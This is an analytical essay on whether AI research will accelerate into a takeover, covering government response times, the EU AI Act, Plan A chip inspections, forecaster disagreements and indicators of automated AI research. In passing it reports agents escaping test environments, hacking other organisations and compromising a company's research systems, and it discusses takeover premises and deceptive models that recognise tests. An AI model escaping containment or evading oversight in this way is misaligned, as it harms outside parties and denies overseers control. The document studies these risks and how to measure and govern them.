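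Secrecy makes favouritism easier. The Center for American Progress notes that the administration was already in court with Anthropic over a separate dispute, and that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. Chan and colleagues raise a similar worry about badly designed powers to slow AI research. A government that can stop every company but one could create the concentration of power that such controls are meant to prevent.

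Controlling only releases may also make AI companies harder to watch. If a company needs approval to sell a model but not to use it, each week of waiting widens the gap between the models its researchers have and those the public has. Defenders also lose access. During the 18 days of export controls, foreign hospitals and software firms could not use Fable 5 to look for flaws in their own systems, while Anthropic's American staff were not barred from using it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach volatile and argues that it undercuts safety and governance worldwide.

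### Europe's powers

The European Union took a slower route, with published rules. The AI Act's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026). The European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

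These powers may soon face their first major test. On 4 December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Commission has no power over such tests because of the Act's research exemption. An investigation could help settle whether European law covers what AI companies do before a release.

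Rules on the use of AI, which matter more to Narayanan and Kapoor's position, have been slower to arrive. In June, European lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the Chartered Governance Institute's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026). The delay does little harm if AI spreads over decades, but it would matter a great deal if AI research accelerated in 2027.

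### How long governments took

The table compares how long governments took in 2026 with how much AI progress companies could make in that time. The third column assumes twice the normal pace, METR's estimate for Anthropic in October. The last assumes fifty times the normal pace, as with Agent-4 in AI 2027.

| Action | Time taken | Progress at 2x | Progress at 50x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export directive, after the release of Fable 5 | 3 days | 6 days | 5 months |
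| Clearance of GPT-5.6, after its limited release | 12 days | 24 days | 1.6 years |
| Withdrawal of the export controls | 18 days | 5 weeks | 2.5 years |
| Executive order, after the announcement of Mythos Preview | 8 weeks | 16 weeks | 8 years |
| Quarterly summary of internal use, at the longest | 3 months | 6 months | 12.5 years |
| Export directive, after staff began using Mythos Preview | 15 weeks | 7 months | 15 years |
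| Planned EU investigation, after OpenAI disclosed its incident | 5 months | 10 months | 21 years |

The same directive appears twice because the response time depends on when one starts counting. Officials acted three days after the public release, but 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff first had a model of that class. For a takeoff inside a company, the 15-week interval is the relevant one, and it might have been longer without a release.

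In AI 2027, eight months pass between Agent-3 and Agent-5, and two between Agent-4 and Agent-5. An action as fast as the export directive would fit easily into either period. An executive order would take nearly all of the shorter one, and a European investigation on this year's schedule would begin after Agent-5 had arrived. A company could also go from Agent-4 to Agent-5 between two quarterly summaries.

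Slower takeoffs give governments more time to act. Chan and colleagues calculate that research would take about a year and a half to reach ten times today's pace, which is long enough for several reports, an investigation and perhaps a new law. Officials would have even longer if each new model still needed months of training. State capacity therefore matters most if research speeds up only to a limited degree, and less in the fastest scenarios unless governments have prepared in advance. Chan and colleagues recommend such preparation because they expect an explosion to outpace normal policymaking.

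Governments have done more than AI 2027 assumed. In the scenario, officials do not vote on whether to keep using a leading model until October 2027, after a leak to the press. The actual US government forced two leading models off the market 16 months earlier, despite its fear of falling behind China. This is evidence against the idea that Washington will always let its leading companies proceed unchecked.

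However, the government acted because customers might misuse a public product. Nobody has yet ordered an AI company to slow its internal research, and officials would need much better information to know when to do so. The events of 2026 give more reason for optimism about governments' ability to make and enforce decisions than about their ability to learn of this research and understand it.

### China and a verified slowdown

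AI 2027 also predicted that China would bring its AI companies together under state control by mid-2026 and make acquiring computing power a top priority. In its review of the scenario, the AI Futures Project concedes that, as far as it knows, this has not happened. The scenario was more accurate about the American lead, predicting that Chinese models would be about six months behind OpenBrain's best. One analysis now puts the gap at about seven months.

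The lack of nationalisation weakens the race premise but does not remove it. American officials can fear Chinese companies even if the state does not run them, and the delay to the executive order in May suggests that they do. The same fear can lead to restrictions such as export controls, which exist to keep technology from foreign rivals. Competition with China therefore does not reliably push Washington towards either speed or caution.

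Plan A would replace this competition with inspections. Under the plan, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would first find the world's AI chips. Most are in data centres as large as small cities, which are hard to hide, and sales records would help locate many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Each side would then move its chips to licensed data centres, which the other could inspect and monitor. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to develop.

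The missing 1.5 per cent may be a serious problem. In AI 2027, OpenBrain begins with 20 per cent of the world's computing power, about 13 times the missing share. A secret project that held all the missing chips could make up the difference with software 13 times as efficient. Because Plan A makes AI research public, the secret project would also start with the leaders' published methods. A slow, open programme could still stay ahead, but only if inspectors kept the secret project small. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain.

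Others doubt that governments could carry out such a plan even with perfect inspections. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A gives America a Chinese-style ability to direct industry and China an American-style openness to auditors. Outside evaluators can supply technical knowledge that officials lack, but not legal authority, public legitimacy or the power to enforce decisions.

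This summer's events support part of Friedman's objection. The American government showed it could direct an AI company within hours, but it did so on disputed legal grounds and reversed itself in less than three weeks. Plan A needs controls that China has reason to trust and that last for more than a decade, through several changes of president.

It also needs the inspection technology to be ready in time. Kokotajlo's simple calculation puts the Automated Coder at roughly spring 2028. A one-year project that began today would finish a few months before then, but a two-year project would not finish until December 2028.

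## Different numbers or different worldviews

The disputes over research speed, defence and government could all be about quantities. If so, both camps share one model of how AI affects the world but enter different values for r, reliability or the speed of diffusion, and good enough measurements would lead them to agree. Scott Alexander takes this approach in his reply for the AI Futures Project. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is a limit on how fast AI can learn from experience, and he treats that limit as a parameter to enter into the group's models.

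In the guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor instead attribute the disagreement to two worldviews, each with its own assumptions, vocabulary, methods and ways of interpreting evidence, all of which reinforce one another. They warn that mixing the two risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", and accept that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong wholesale. Alexander partly agrees, calling the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic".

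The warning against mixing premises from different worldviews is too strong. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a reader can accept their economic argument without their safety argument. Buterin combines very fast progress with successful defence, which is coherent as long as the defenders share in the progress. Assuming that attackers adopt new technology quickly and defenders slowly, or the reverse, would be inconsistent without a reason for the difference.

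### Recursive self-improvement as a test case

Alexander considers recursive self-improvement the key point of disagreement. He expects it to produce systems so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of what AI cannot do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor, who place the decisive bottlenecks elsewhere, barely discuss it. Narayanan told O'Reilly that self-improvement, if it arrived, would follow the usual patterns of technology.

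The two camps use different causal diagrams. Both diagrams have an arrow from AI research to AI capability and include outside limits such as regulation and the need for real-world data. The AI Futures Project adds an arrow from capability back to those limits, because a very capable system might persuade officials to relax regulations, or learn from much less data. Narayanan and Kapoor leave this arrow out. A missing arrow is the same as an arrow with a strength of zero, so one model could represent both views, but nobody can measure the arrow's strength for systems far more capable than today's.

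Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. This suggests that self-improvement is a crux for them too, though a much weaker one than for Alexander.

In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called the normal-technology framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". Alexander had replied to a similar point in 2025 that his group's model contains no discontinuities, only smooth but very steep curves. A takeoff exactly as AI 2027 describes it might therefore not count as a discontinuity. If both sides instead named a rate, such as a tenfold rise in the pace of research within a year, this part of the dispute would be about numbers.

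### How differences multiply

Suppose a takeover requires five independent premises to be true: AI research accelerates sharply, the resulting systems are misaligned, safeguards fail to contain them, outside defences fail, and governments do not step in. If a worried forecaster gives each premise a probability of 0.7 and a sceptic gives each 0.2, the worried forecaster's probability of takeover is 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent, and the sceptic's is 0.2^5, or about 0.03 per cent. These results differ about 500-fold, although the two forecasters differ only 3.5-fold on each premise.

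| Premises on which the sceptic moves from 0.2 to 0.7 | Sceptic's chance of a takeover |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 17% |

Becoming certain of one premise would therefore raise the sceptic's overall probability only to 0.16 per cent. Moderate disagreements on every premise can look like a difference in worldview when people compare only their conclusions.

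In reality the premises depend on one another. A fast takeoff gives people less time to check each new system, puts followers further behind the leader and outpaces legislation. Suppose both forecasters give each of the other four premises a 0.7 chance of being true after a fast takeoff and a 0.1 chance after a slow one, and disagree only about the chance of a fast takeoff.

| | Sceptic | Worried forecaster |
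|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fast takeoff | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Chance of each other premise, asked about separately | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Product of the five separate answers | 0.05% | 5% |
| Actual chance that all five are true | 4.8% | 17% |

The sceptic's 0.22 is an average over both kinds of takeoff (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1). Someone who asked about each premise separately would find five disagreements, and multiplying the answers would give a gap of about 110-fold. The real gap is 3.5-fold, and it would disappear if the two sides agreed about takeoff.

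Real arguments can have this structure. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares what two computer scientists said in separate podcast interviews. Yann LeCun considers the catastrophic risks overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. The paper identifies seven points of conflict, four of which would disappear if the two agreed on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

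The total also depends on how likely defence is to fail, not just on speed. If the worried forecaster adopted Buterin's view and lowered the chance that defence fails from 0.7 to 0.2, the total would drop from 17 to 4.8 per cent.

Exact probabilities may also be the wrong tool. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in this field. It gives the example of a die with a star on one face and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is somewhere between 1/6 and 4/6, and giving a single number would hide how little one knows. Likewise, someone who knows only that five independent premises each have a probability between 20 and 70 per cent canconclude only that the probability of all five being true is between 0.03 and 17 per cent.

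### When the camps met

In July 2025 CSET held a closed workshop on automating AI research. Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team attended, as did Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought the two teams together and drafted the joint statement, which the others rewrote until they thought it represented their views. It came out in November and lists 11 points of agreement.

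The two camps' agreement about the next few years is weak evidence that they agree about the decades after them. The AI 2027 team's median dates for strong AGI were already 2030 or later, so both camps expected the late 2020s to look fairly normal. An intelligence explosion can also look almost the same in its first year as a burst of progress that later fizzles out.

Once the two teams had fixed a definition of strong AGI, they agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and would not be one if that happened within a decade. The remaining question is how likely strong AGI is to arrive that soon, and the answer can at least be stated as a probability.

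CSET's own account of the workshop gives more support to the worldview reading. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants easily talked past one another because they had different mental models of automation:

- **Explosion:** AI does more and more of the research, each bottleneck soon gives way, and people end up with no part in it.
- **Fizzle:** AI does more and more of the research, but the returns are too small to sustain the acceleration and capabilities level off.
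- **Amdahl's law:** some tasks resist automation, and they set the overall pace.
- **Expanding pie:** progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do, so they remain central even if research moves very fast.

The first two are the same model with different values of r, and the third adds a share of tasks that AI cannot do. The expanding pie is harder to fit into this model, because nobody can say what share of the work AI has automated if the list of tasks keeps growing.

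Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the disagreement, since each side can explain away evidence against its view. At the time of the workshop, AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. One side saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while the other blamed a lack of software tools that developers would soon supply. A rising share of automated tasks is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that full automation is close or that developers have finished automating the tasks that are easiest to specify and check. Later evidence can still rule out such explanations, for example if models keep failing after better tools arrive.

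Despite all this, the participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that people should start preparing for it.

### What researchers think

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews.

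Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. Yet optimists and sceptics often both divided research into having ideas and carrying them out, and thought having ideas would be harder to automate. They seem to share a model but put different numbers into it.

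The interviews also suggest why those values differ. Company researchers said they discussed self-improvement regularly at work, with their leaders' encouragement, and one said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. A professor called scepticism part of academic culture, and another participant said that academics who raise the subject risk looking like crackpots. People who already believe in fast progress may also be more likely to join AI companies, which have a financial reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. The divide could therefore come from better information inside the companies, from who joins them, or from incentives, and the interviews are not enough to separate these explanations.

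The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on self-improvement or through contacts in an AI safety training programme. One person developed the categories, and an AI model sorted many of the answers into them. The counts are sometimes inconsistent. According to the summary, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their best research models for internal use, but according to the results section, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer did.

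Concern inside the companies has since become more public. The Institute for Progress reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Their letter said the companies were close to fully automating this research. The signers are not a random sample of employees, but they far outnumber the people Field and colleagues interviewed.

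Koçak and colleagues studied a wider group by using language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. About 40 per cent of these concerned cause and effect, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent present facts and 11 per cent values. Facts made up 39 per cent of the premises in the arguments, about twice their share of the root disagreements.

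As Narayanan and Kapoor's reading predicts, a large share of the disagreement is about cause and effect, but this does not make the dispute impossible to settle. Koçak and colleagues note that research and critical tests can narrow causal disagreements, whereas disagreements about values need negotiation. However, most of the speakers they paired never debated each other and might have conceded some points in a real conversation.

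### An attempt at agreement

In spring 2023, two years before AI 2027 was published, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 experts concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, debated and looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

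*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) reports very little convergence between the concerned group and the sceptics. The concerned group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Several of those who changed their minds credited outside events, such as the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4, rather than the arguments. The final medians differed by a factor of about 170. If a catastrophe required five independent premises to hold, this gap would arise if the concerned group gave each premise a probability of about 0.72 and the sceptics about 0.26.

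One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or about 5 per cent. This figure averages over both possible answers, weighted by how likely the participants thought them, so it can hide large changes of mind. In one illustration, a question is only 5 to 10 per cent as informative as knowing the future, yet an unlikely answer would cut a concerned person's estimate from 25 to 6 per cent. The effects of several cruxes also can't be added up, because their answers are related.

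Jhrosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the dispute was about timing, since the groups' estimates for a broader set of very bad outcomes over a thousand years were much closer, at 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics.

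The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022, in the tournament that led to this project. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, so past accuracy does not show which group to believe.

Experts are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and roughly half from each expert's own uncertainty.

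### Which disputes come down to numbers

Many of the disputes become questions about parameters once people define their terms. Alexander says AI is apparently the fastest-spreading technology ever, and Narayanan and Kapoor completely disagree. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that it apparently took another year to reach 200 million. They add that user counts don't show how much people use it or what for. Both sides can be right, because AI has spread quickly by number of users but slowly by changes to work, but they still have to decide which measure matters for a takeover.

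Toner and colleagues describe a similar disagreement among workshop participants. Some found it self-evident that AI able to automate AI research would be good at most other things, while others expected each new field to require expensive data. Which group is right depends on how much data a system needs to learn a new task and how much it must learn from experiments run one after another. Researchers can study both.

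The disagreement over what "AGI" means is harder to express as a number. The AI 2027 team treats AGI as a property of a system, which a company could in principle create in its data centre. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a joint property of the system and its environment, and they argue that people might not know, even in hindsight, whether someone had built it. The same model could therefore count as AGI for one camp and not for the other. The definition in the joint statement lets both camps discuss the consequences of AGI, but it does not settle whether laboratory tests could ever establish that AGI exists.

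They also disagree about whether detailed scenarios are a sensible tool. When the AI 2027 team asks what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to answer, because they think such forecasting makes sense only within the AI 2027 team's worldview and that people's choices could lead to very different futures. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* gives them some support, since it predicted the technology remarkably well but, as he has conceded, mostly got its social effects wrong. Alexander complains that he could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to commit to a timeline, which is a fair complaint where their policy advice depends on there being plenty of time. A scenario can also be useful without being a good forecast, because writing one forces people to show how their premises fit together.

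The remaining dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. They also argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models. *On different worldviews*, a blog post by someone who leans towards their side, describes their position as something like a null hypothesis, which stands until evidence overturns it.

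Alexander objects that people cannot calculate the risk of nuclear war objectively either, although Narayanan and Kapoor do not class it as speculative. He also recalls that in early March 2020 some commentators thought a Covid-19 pandemic too speculative to worry about, because predicting one required several unproven assumptions. He thinks great uncertainty is no reason to act as if one were safe.

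Measurements of AI cannot settle where the burden of proof should lie, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. But people with very different estimates of the risk may want the same precautions. One sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project thought that a 1 per cent chance that 60 per cent of humanity would die called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance.

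## Which disagreements evidence can settle soon

Evidence can narrow a dispute only if the two sides expect different results. Suppose one forecaster gives a result an 80 per cent chance and another gives it 20 per cent. If the result occurs, an onlooker who trusted them equally should favour the first forecaster by four to one. If they had given it 90 and 80 per cent, the odds would be only nine to eight. Most news about AI capabilities resembles the second case, because both camps expected models to keep improving quickly in the late 2020s.

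For takeover scenarios, the result must also come before the danger, and someone outside the AI companies must be able to see it. Outside access is hard to get because the best evidence of a speed-up is often useful to rivals. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

### Which premises are testable

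Four of the nine disputed premises look testable by about 2028: the automation of research, physical limits, reliability and adoption. Evidence can partly test four more (acceleration, alignment, defence and government), but it covers only today's systems, which are far weaker than those in the scenarios. Nobody can test the premise about power until superhuman AI exists.

Some of the dates in the table come from companies' own targets. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate from recent trends that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. The other dates in the table are rough estimates.

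| Premise | Observation | Who holds the data | Which way the result points | Likely date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation of research | Whether AI completes open-ended research without people steering it | AI companies, outside testers | Success favours the fast scenarios; lasting dependence on people favours the sceptics | Mid-2028 |
| Physical limits | How much research slows when a team has far fewer chips | AI companies, well-funded outside laboratories | A small loss favours an explosion; a large loss favours a low ceiling | 2027–28, if someone runs the trials |
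| Reliability | How often AI finishes long jobs that no computer can score | CRUX, Epoch AI, employers | Rare failures favour the fast scenarios; slow improvement favours Narayanan and Kapoor | 2027–28 |
| Adoption | How soon new models act unsupervised in AI companies, armies and hospitals | Companies, governments, statistical agencies | Speed in hospitals counts against slow diffusion; delay there does not count against AI 2027 | Every year |
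| Acceleration | Whether software improves faster and faster on constant hardware | AI companies, METR | A steadily rising pace favours an explosion; a single jump fits both views | Early signs by 2028 |
| Alignment | Whether deception and reward-seeking grow with training | AI companies, Apollo Research | Growth counts against good goals by default; a decline is ambiguous if models recognise tests | With each new model |
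| Defence | How far trustworthy AI trails the leader, and how fast people install protection | Epoch AI, AISI, security agencies | Short gaps and quick installation favour Buterin | Every few months, for today's AI |
| Government | Whether officials learn of a major internal advance and act before release | AI companies, governments | Early action counts against the race ending | At the next major advance |
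| Power | Whether superhuman AI can gain lasting control | Nobody | No earlier result is decisive | Not in advance |

### Experiments with fewer chips

A company with millions of AI researchers might work a hundred times faster or only a few times faster, depending on how easily labour can replace computing power. Past estimates come from company accounts, in which staff, chips and models all grew together, so their separate effects are hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill suggest experiments that randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much each group improves the software.

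Taking away most of a team's chips while keeping all its staff imitates the situation after automation, when there is far more labour per chip. The table applies the constant-elasticity formula to such a team, with equal weights on labour and computing power.

| ρ | Ceiling on the speed-up | Output with 1/4 of the chips | With 1/10 | With 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50% | 32% | 10% |
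| −0.2 | 32x | 48% | 28% | 6% |
| −0.5 | 4x | 44% | 23% | 3% |
| −1 | 2x | 40% | 18% | 2% |

With a quarter of the chips, research with no ceiling would differ from research with a 32x ceiling by only two percentage points, which differences in skill between teams would easily hide. With a hundredth of the chips, one team would achieve nearly twice as much as the other, which a large trial might detect. A useful experiment therefore has to cut chip budgets drastically. It also has to last long enough for researchers to find new ways of working, or it will make chips look harder to replace than they are.

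Such a trial would not show whether small experiments reveal what works in the largest models. To find out, Ho and Whitfill propose taking methods discovered in small training runs and trying them in large ones. If the methods usually carry over, a shortage of near-frontier experiments matters less. But very few organisations can afford a training run at the largest scale. Another proposal is to vary the data and the algorithms separately to measure how much of past progress came from better data. If most of it did, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely.

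Trammell proposes a trial that gives the same problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents. It needs no human subjects, and anyone who can pay for the computing could run it now.

OpenAI came close to testing by accident how having fewer chips affects research. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, and within a week the computing power for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 per cent. But OpenAI found that researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline, so the episode does not show the effect of a cut in total chips. OpenAI also published where the chips went, but not how much the researchers achieved with them.

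Better data on how companies spend their research budgets would improve the estimates of r, even without experiments. Chan and colleagues say economists need to know how companies divide this spending among people, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers. Companies have these figures, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report them.

### Indicators from inside the companies

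Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 indicators of how much AI research machines do, how fast AI progresses and whether people can still oversee the work. Several bear directly on the dispute:

- **Trials of people, AI and mixed teams on the same research tasks.** If AI alone does as well as a mixed team, people no longer add much. If mixed teams stay ahead as models improve, that supports the "expanding pie" view, in which people remain central.
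- **The computing power needed to reach a fixed score.** If it halves in a year, efficiency has doubled. An explosion requires the yearly gain itself to keep growing.
- **How researchers spend their time.** Software could record whether they are moving from writing code to checking it, and which tasks still take up their day.
- **Defects in AI's work, sorted by how closely people reviewed it.** This would show whether companies can safely give up human review.

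No single indicator is enough. For example, AI's growing role in important research decisions would be more worrying if defects in its work were also increasing.

Anthropic published its own measurements in September 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, the company collected about 15,000 research tasks from its July records and messages and sorted them into 378 types. Claude investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, including the 26 per cent it led, but did none of it fully autonomously.

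One weakness of the index is that an AI system rates automation at the company that made it, though outsiders could check a sample of the ratings. Another is that the list of tasks comes from a single month. If people move on to new kinds of work and Anthropic does not update the list, the index could approach 100 per cent while people remain essential.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work; before June, the ratio had been below one. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output. Experiments per researcher reached a record, but OpenAI notes that its supply of chips had also grown.

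OpenAI's most useful figure may be how often people have to intervene. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If that share fell towards zero while the tasks grew longer, unreliability would no longer hold back automation. If it stayed high, faster agents would mainly create more supervision work for people.

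Ajeya Cotra has suggested similar indicators. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, reports that she would track the share of code changes that AI both wrote and reviewed, and how much authority companies give AI over larger decisions. She would also like companies to publish their best internal test scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. This would prevent a company from hiding a growing lead by holding back its best model, as the leading company does in AI 2027.

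Cotra prefers publication to confidential reports. She doubts that a small government agency could interpret unfamiliar evidence quickly or convince the public of a danger by itself. An anonymous industry average would not protect companies well, because there are so few that people could guess whose figures were whose.

Access to private data does not guarantee a clear answer. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's index scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny reports a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data widen the range to between 1.1 and 2.9. With that much uncertainty, only a large further acceleration would be detectable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data but could conclude only that it was "plausible" that Anthropic's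 July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its own risk assessors have. That would help with verification, but someone still has to decide what to do in response to the figures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that Anthropic has not proposed values of these metrics at which it would limit automation.

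### Early warnings and expert forecasts

CRUX, the group that had an agent publish an iPhone app, tries to find the best that AI can do, because an ability that costs $1,000 to demonstrate today may soon be cheap. It therefore gives agents generous budgets and has people help with incidental obstacles, such as a website's check that a visitor is human. CRUX told Apple about its result a month before publication so that the company could prepare for a flood of apps published by agents.

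Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that each such test has a sample of one and is hard to repeat. A success can show that a task is possible, but not how often an agent would succeed, and a failure may reflect a poor set-up. The tests still suit this dispute because the CRUX group includes Narayanan and Kapoor as well as people with other expectations about AI. If CRUX found that an agent could do open-ended AI research, sceptics would find the result hard to dismiss.

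The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks AI experts, economists and superforecasters what will happen over the next six months, year and five years. The forecasters also give their reasons, so others can later compare how accurate different worldviews were.

Most forecasters have so far underestimated AI's abilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares his own and others' LEAP forecasts with what happened. He was more optimistic than most in expecting AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would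 not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

This combination fits both camps' views, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to advance far faster than its effects, and AI 2027 requires only that AI companies, government and the military adopt AI quickly. To separate the camps, the panel could ask whether software progress will speed up tenfold within a year, or whether a hospital will let AI prescribe drugs unsupervised by 2029.

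Forecasts cannot replace measurements, because even well-informed people can be wrong by decades. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one such problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

### Comparing AI 2027 with events

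Of the three works, only AI 2027 makes enough dated predictions to be checked against events as they happen. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the scenario's quantitative measures were advancing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75 per cent in July, and the AI Futures Project gave a range of roughly 70 to 90 per cent in its later update.

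The figure depends partly on the method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65 per cent by first grouping the predictions into categories. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75 per cent, and taking their median gave 84 per cent, though they consider this a worse indicator.

The single figure also hides large differences:

| Measure | AI 2027 | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
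| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Largest AI company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

The speed-up of AI research, which matters most to the scenario, was behind schedule, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping research when the scenario began.

At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in staff and training compute, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both calculations apply the slowdown evenly across the whole scenario. But a bottleneck might have no visible effect until AI had automated most of the research, and then stop the acceleration.

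The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the takeoff. Both camps expected rapid progress in these years, so the good match so far hardly favours either. A very poor match would have been more informative, because the later steps in AI 2027 depend on the earlier ones.

### What stays untestable until late

The value of r after full automation is one of the most important unknowns, and evidence about it will probably arrive too late. In the earlier worked example, an r of 0.8 is hard to distinguish from an r of 1.4 in the first year after automation, though the difference is obvious after three years.

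But if automation immediately made research five times faster, those three years would take only about seven months. Most of the time for a response would be gone before observers were sure that progress was exploding. Estimates made beforehand may also not apply, because they describe research that people still partly do.

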